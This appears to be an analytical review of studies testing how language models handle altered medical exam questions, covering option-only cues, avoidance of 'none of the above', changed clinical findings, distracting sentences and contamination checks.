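Options written by human examiners also contain clues to the correct answer. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the options alone. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 44.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B each scored about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores passed 50% only on the medical parts of MMLU, where GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached about 52%.

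Smaller open models get less from the options than GPT-5-mini does. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions by Discrimination*, tested five of them on the five-option version of MedQA. Without the question, the models averaged 27.8%, compared with 20% for random guessing. If a model either identifies the correct answer from the options or picks at random, these models would have identified about a tenth of the answers, and GPT-5-mini about a quarter.

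These scores measure what a model can do with the options alone, which may differ from what it does when it can also read the question. In tests on sentence pairs, Srikanth and Rudinger found that models given both sentences mostly did not rely on a cue that would have worked. A model may also have memorised the specific question and recall it when it recognises the options.

Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question only in a side experiment. In their main experiment, they put each question to the models in seven formats. One was the original. In four others, they moved the right answer to position D, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, or asked for the three wrong options. In the sixth, they replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options". In the seventh, they removed the options, and the model had to write its own answer.

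They then calculated two measures of reliability. ReAcc is the percentage of questions that a model gets right in all seven formats. ReCon is the percentage on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. The table shows averages over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU.

| Model | Average accuracy across formats | Accuracy when "None of the provided options" is right | ReAcc | ReCon |
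|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 55.2% | 45.6% | 50.7% |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that high accuracy hides low reliability, but most of the apparent unreliability of the three large models comes from one format, "None of the provided options". A model's ReAcc can't be higher than its accuracy in its worst format, and all three models did much worse in this format than in the others. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% in it and at least 80% in every other format. Its ReAcc was 58.0%, only six points below its score in the worst format. Small models are less stable in general. Google's MedGemma-4B, for example, had a ReAcc of only 3.3%.

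### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*) studied the same kind of change on its own. They replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", then kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. Six models answered both versions of these questions and were told to reason step by step.

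| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table; three of the drops are matched to the wrong models in its results paragraph. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, as if they had been calculated on 74 questions instead of 68. The large drops are far too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's drop is less certain, because it got only six fewer questions right overall. Under an exact McNemar test, that drop is significant only if the model never got an altered question right when it had missed the original.

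Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions of a question, because the clinical reasoning is the same. Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering.

However, the altered question is probably harder in itself, because a model has to not only find the best remaining option but also decide that it is not good enough. NBME advises question writers that wrong options can be partly right. If myasthenia gravis is removed, a model may still consider polymyositis the most likely of the remaining diagnoses, and the question asks for the most likely diagnosis. The clinician's check removed 32 questions, presumably including many with this problem, but it depended on one person's judgement of which questions to remove.

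Models also seem to avoid "none of the above" options regardless of the medical content. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question and made "None of the provided options" the right answer, GPT-5-mini chose it only 3.5% of the time on MedQA and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 0.8%. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The wording of the extra option matters too. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on difficult published cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, with the right answer removed and three wrong ones left. The model chose "None of the above" about half the time, but the rate fell to 25% when that option was relabelled "I don't know" and to 20% when it was "I need assistance". These labels don't mean quite the same thing, since a model that was sure all three diagnoses were wrong would have no reason to say it didn't know. But the patient and the wrong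 options were identical, so the difference can't come from medical knowledge.

The open-ended format in *ReMedQA* is better evidence about whether models need to see the right answer. GPT-5-mini got 85.8% right when it had to write its own answer without any options. So it can usually produce the right answer without seeing it, yet it often fails to reject three wrong options. That fits a bias against "none" better than mere recognition of familiar answers. The 85.8% score warrants some caution because other language models graded the written answers.

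A bias against "none" may be a shortcut. If that option is seldom right in the exams a model has learned from, avoiding it would raise the model's score on ordinary tests. But the shortcut would depend on how people write exams, and we would learn little from it about associations between diseases and symptoms. FBPR would do far worse than any of the six models on the altered questions, because it would search for "None of the other answers" as if that were the name of a disease, find hardly any mentions near the patient's symptoms, and almost never choose it.

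Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on the altered questions. Such a test would show how much harder the altered format is for people who know the medicine. It would also help to add "None of the other answers" to the original questions as a wrong option, so that the two versions differ less in format.

Whatever its cause, this failure could mislead doctors. A doctor may give a model a list of possible diagnoses that omits the right one, and the model may pick from the list anyway.

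### When one finding changes

A fairer test changes the evidence but keeps a right answer among the possible diagnoses. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started from DDXPlus, a dataset of simulated patients, and chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the finding that favoured the correct diagnosis with one that favoured the other. They call the original the control case and the edited version the trap case.

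In one control case, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He has had a spontaneous pneumothorax before (air leaking into the space around a lung, which makes the lung collapse), and so has someone in his family. The diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The trap case keeps the family history but replaces his own earlier pneumothorax with a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the intended diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism.

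The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs where the model gets the control right and repeats that diagnosis on the trap) / (pairs where the model gets the control right)

GPT-5 diagnosed about 2,923 of the control cases correctly and repeated the same diagnosis on about 1,516 of the matching trap cases, a rate of 51.9%. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

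| Model | Control cases right | Bias Trap Rate | Trap right, given control right | Some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to these traps because they form stronger expectations and ignore contrary evidence. The last two columns suggest a different reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower Bias Trap Rate than GPT-5 because it gave a third diagnosis more often, not because it got more of the trap cases right. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, also got about 29% of these traps right. So stronger models don't seem to handle the changed finding better, but the figures don't show that they handle it worse.

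Some of the mistakes may be defensible. A young smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of pneumothorax could still have a pneumothorax, even if he once had a clot in his leg, and a doctor would order a scan before deciding. Chen and colleagues had four physicians review 1,500 of the pairs, and 96.1% met all their standards, including whether each diagnosis was appropriate. The review is a good check on quality, but it does not show how often doctors would make the same mistakes, because approving a proposed diagnosis is easier than reaching it unaided.

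Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the trap case pointed to the rival diagnosis. Yet all three models often missed that diagnosis when they had to find it themselves. They seem able to interpret the changed finding but often fail to use it. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the finding never appeared in its written reasoning.

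Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to statistical shortcuts, but this is an interpretation because they did not count anything in a training corpus. In the chest pain example, word counts might even favour the right answer, because people often write about deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism together. A model that followed this association would have switched diagnosis. However, "pneumothorax" is still in the text, and a program counting words would find it in every mention of the disease.

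Researchers could test this by running FBPR on both cases in each pair. If models kept the old diagnosis mostly when the counts still favoured it, association would be a good explanation. If they kept it just as often when the counts favoured the new one, they would more likely be overlooking the changed finding or giving too much weight to the rest of the case.

### Adding text to the question

Researchers can also add text to a question while leaving every finding in place. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, a study from Amazon, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had nine models write a diagnosis for each of 512 MedQA cases without answer options. They then scattered ten sentences about the patient's everyday life through each case.

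Ten added sentences lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest drop among the nine models. A single added sentence lowered it by 3.5 points. Blank space of the same length as the ten sentences did not lower it, so the sentences' content caused the drop, not their length. The strongest models' accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.9% to 79.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 72.6% to 70.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and neither drop was statistically significant.

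In one case, a 61-year-old man's kidneys are failing two weeks after doctors threaded a tube into his heart arteries. The procedure probably dislodged cholesterol, which blocked small vessels in his kidneys and feet. The altered question adds that he recently put granite countertops in his kitchen. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that granite contains silica, a risk factor for scleroderma, and concluded that he had a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the countertops but treated them as irrelevant, and gave the right diagnosis.

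An association seems to have misled the model here, although a written explanation may not show what drove the answer. The association is real, since breathing in silica dust raises the risk of scleroderma. Cai and colleagues had one clinician check the added sentences for a tenth of the cases, and the clinician judged them all irrelevant. The countertop example suggests that a few may not be entirely irrelevant, but the countertops are very weak evidence compared with the recent procedure and the biopsy.

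Cai and colleagues also reworded the cases in a conversational style without changing the medical facts. This should greatly reduce a model's accuracy if that accuracy depends on having memorised the questions word for word. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not change, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 3.4 points. Word-for-word recall therefore can't explain much of their accuracy, although a model could still recognise a reworded case.

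Xiao and colleagues added passages from medical textbooks to MedQA questions to help models answer them. For each question, a language model picked out up to three key findings, and a program searched the textbooks for passages that mention both a finding and one of the options. This is close to what FBPR counts, except that the model is also given the passages. With the passages added, the average accuracy of five open models, all reasoning step by step, fell from 71.6% to 66.4%.

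Xiao and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini condense the passages into one sentence per option, describing what sets that option apart from the others. With these, average accuracy rose to 75.5%. Separate passages linking muscle weakness to polymyositis and to myasthenia gravis are of little use without a fact that distinguishes the two diseases.

That explanation is plausible, but the passages were also about six times as long as the condensed sentences, so length may account for some of the difference. GPT-5 mini may also have hinted at the answers. Xiao and colleagues tried to prevent this by never showing it the full case, but it did see the key findings, the final question and the options, which may often be enough to work out the diagnosis. As a control, they had it write general background notes on each option from the same information. Without step-by-step reasoning, those notes raised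 average accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 7.9 for the distinguishing sentences. So extra text from a stronger model is not enough by itself to produce the larger gain. But the instruction to describe what sets each option apart may still have led GPT-5 mini to give more hints.

### Questions nobody had published

In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) wrote 50 questions that had never appeared anywhere, instead of altering old ones, and took another 50 from a published exam-preparation book. In February 2026, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered all 100 questions in both English and Turkish.

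The models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 4.1 points worse on the new questions to 1.3 points better. Before the study, Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues had decided to call the two sets equivalent if this whole interval lay within five points of zero. It does, and they take this as evidence against strong contamination.

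The test could easily have missed a good deal of memorisation. Suppose the two sets are equally hard, and the models would score 97% on either without memorising anything. If they had memorised half of the published questions, they would score about 98.5% on that set, a gap of 1.5 points, which is almost exactly what the study found. Even if they had memorised every published question, the gap would be only three points, and its interval would extend just past the five-point limit. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues acknowledge that scores this close to 100% limit what the comparison can detect.

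The 97% is more informative than the comparison because it shows that these models can answer a genetics question correctly without having seen it. But the new questions cover the same standard genetics as the old ones, so a model could answer many of them from general associations, and the study does not distinguish this from reasoning.

The 23 errors among the 1,000 answers are suggestive. Five came from a question about the chance that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Her mother is certainly a carrier, so her own chance starts at 1/2, but she has three healthy sons. If she were a carrier, each son would have had a 1/2 chance of being healthy, or 1/8 for all three. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is a carrier is

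(1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

FBPR uses the same rule, but its numbers come from the family and can't be looked up in text. Another five errors came from a question about the smallest human chromosome. The right answer is chromosome 21, but every model that got it wrong chose 22, which used to be taught as the smallest. Training text could easily explain that mistake.

On every question with more than one error, each error was the same wrong answer. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues suggest that the models may share associations or training data. But part of this agreement is within a single model, since the study's figures imply that 10 of the 23 errors came from a model missing the same question in both languages.
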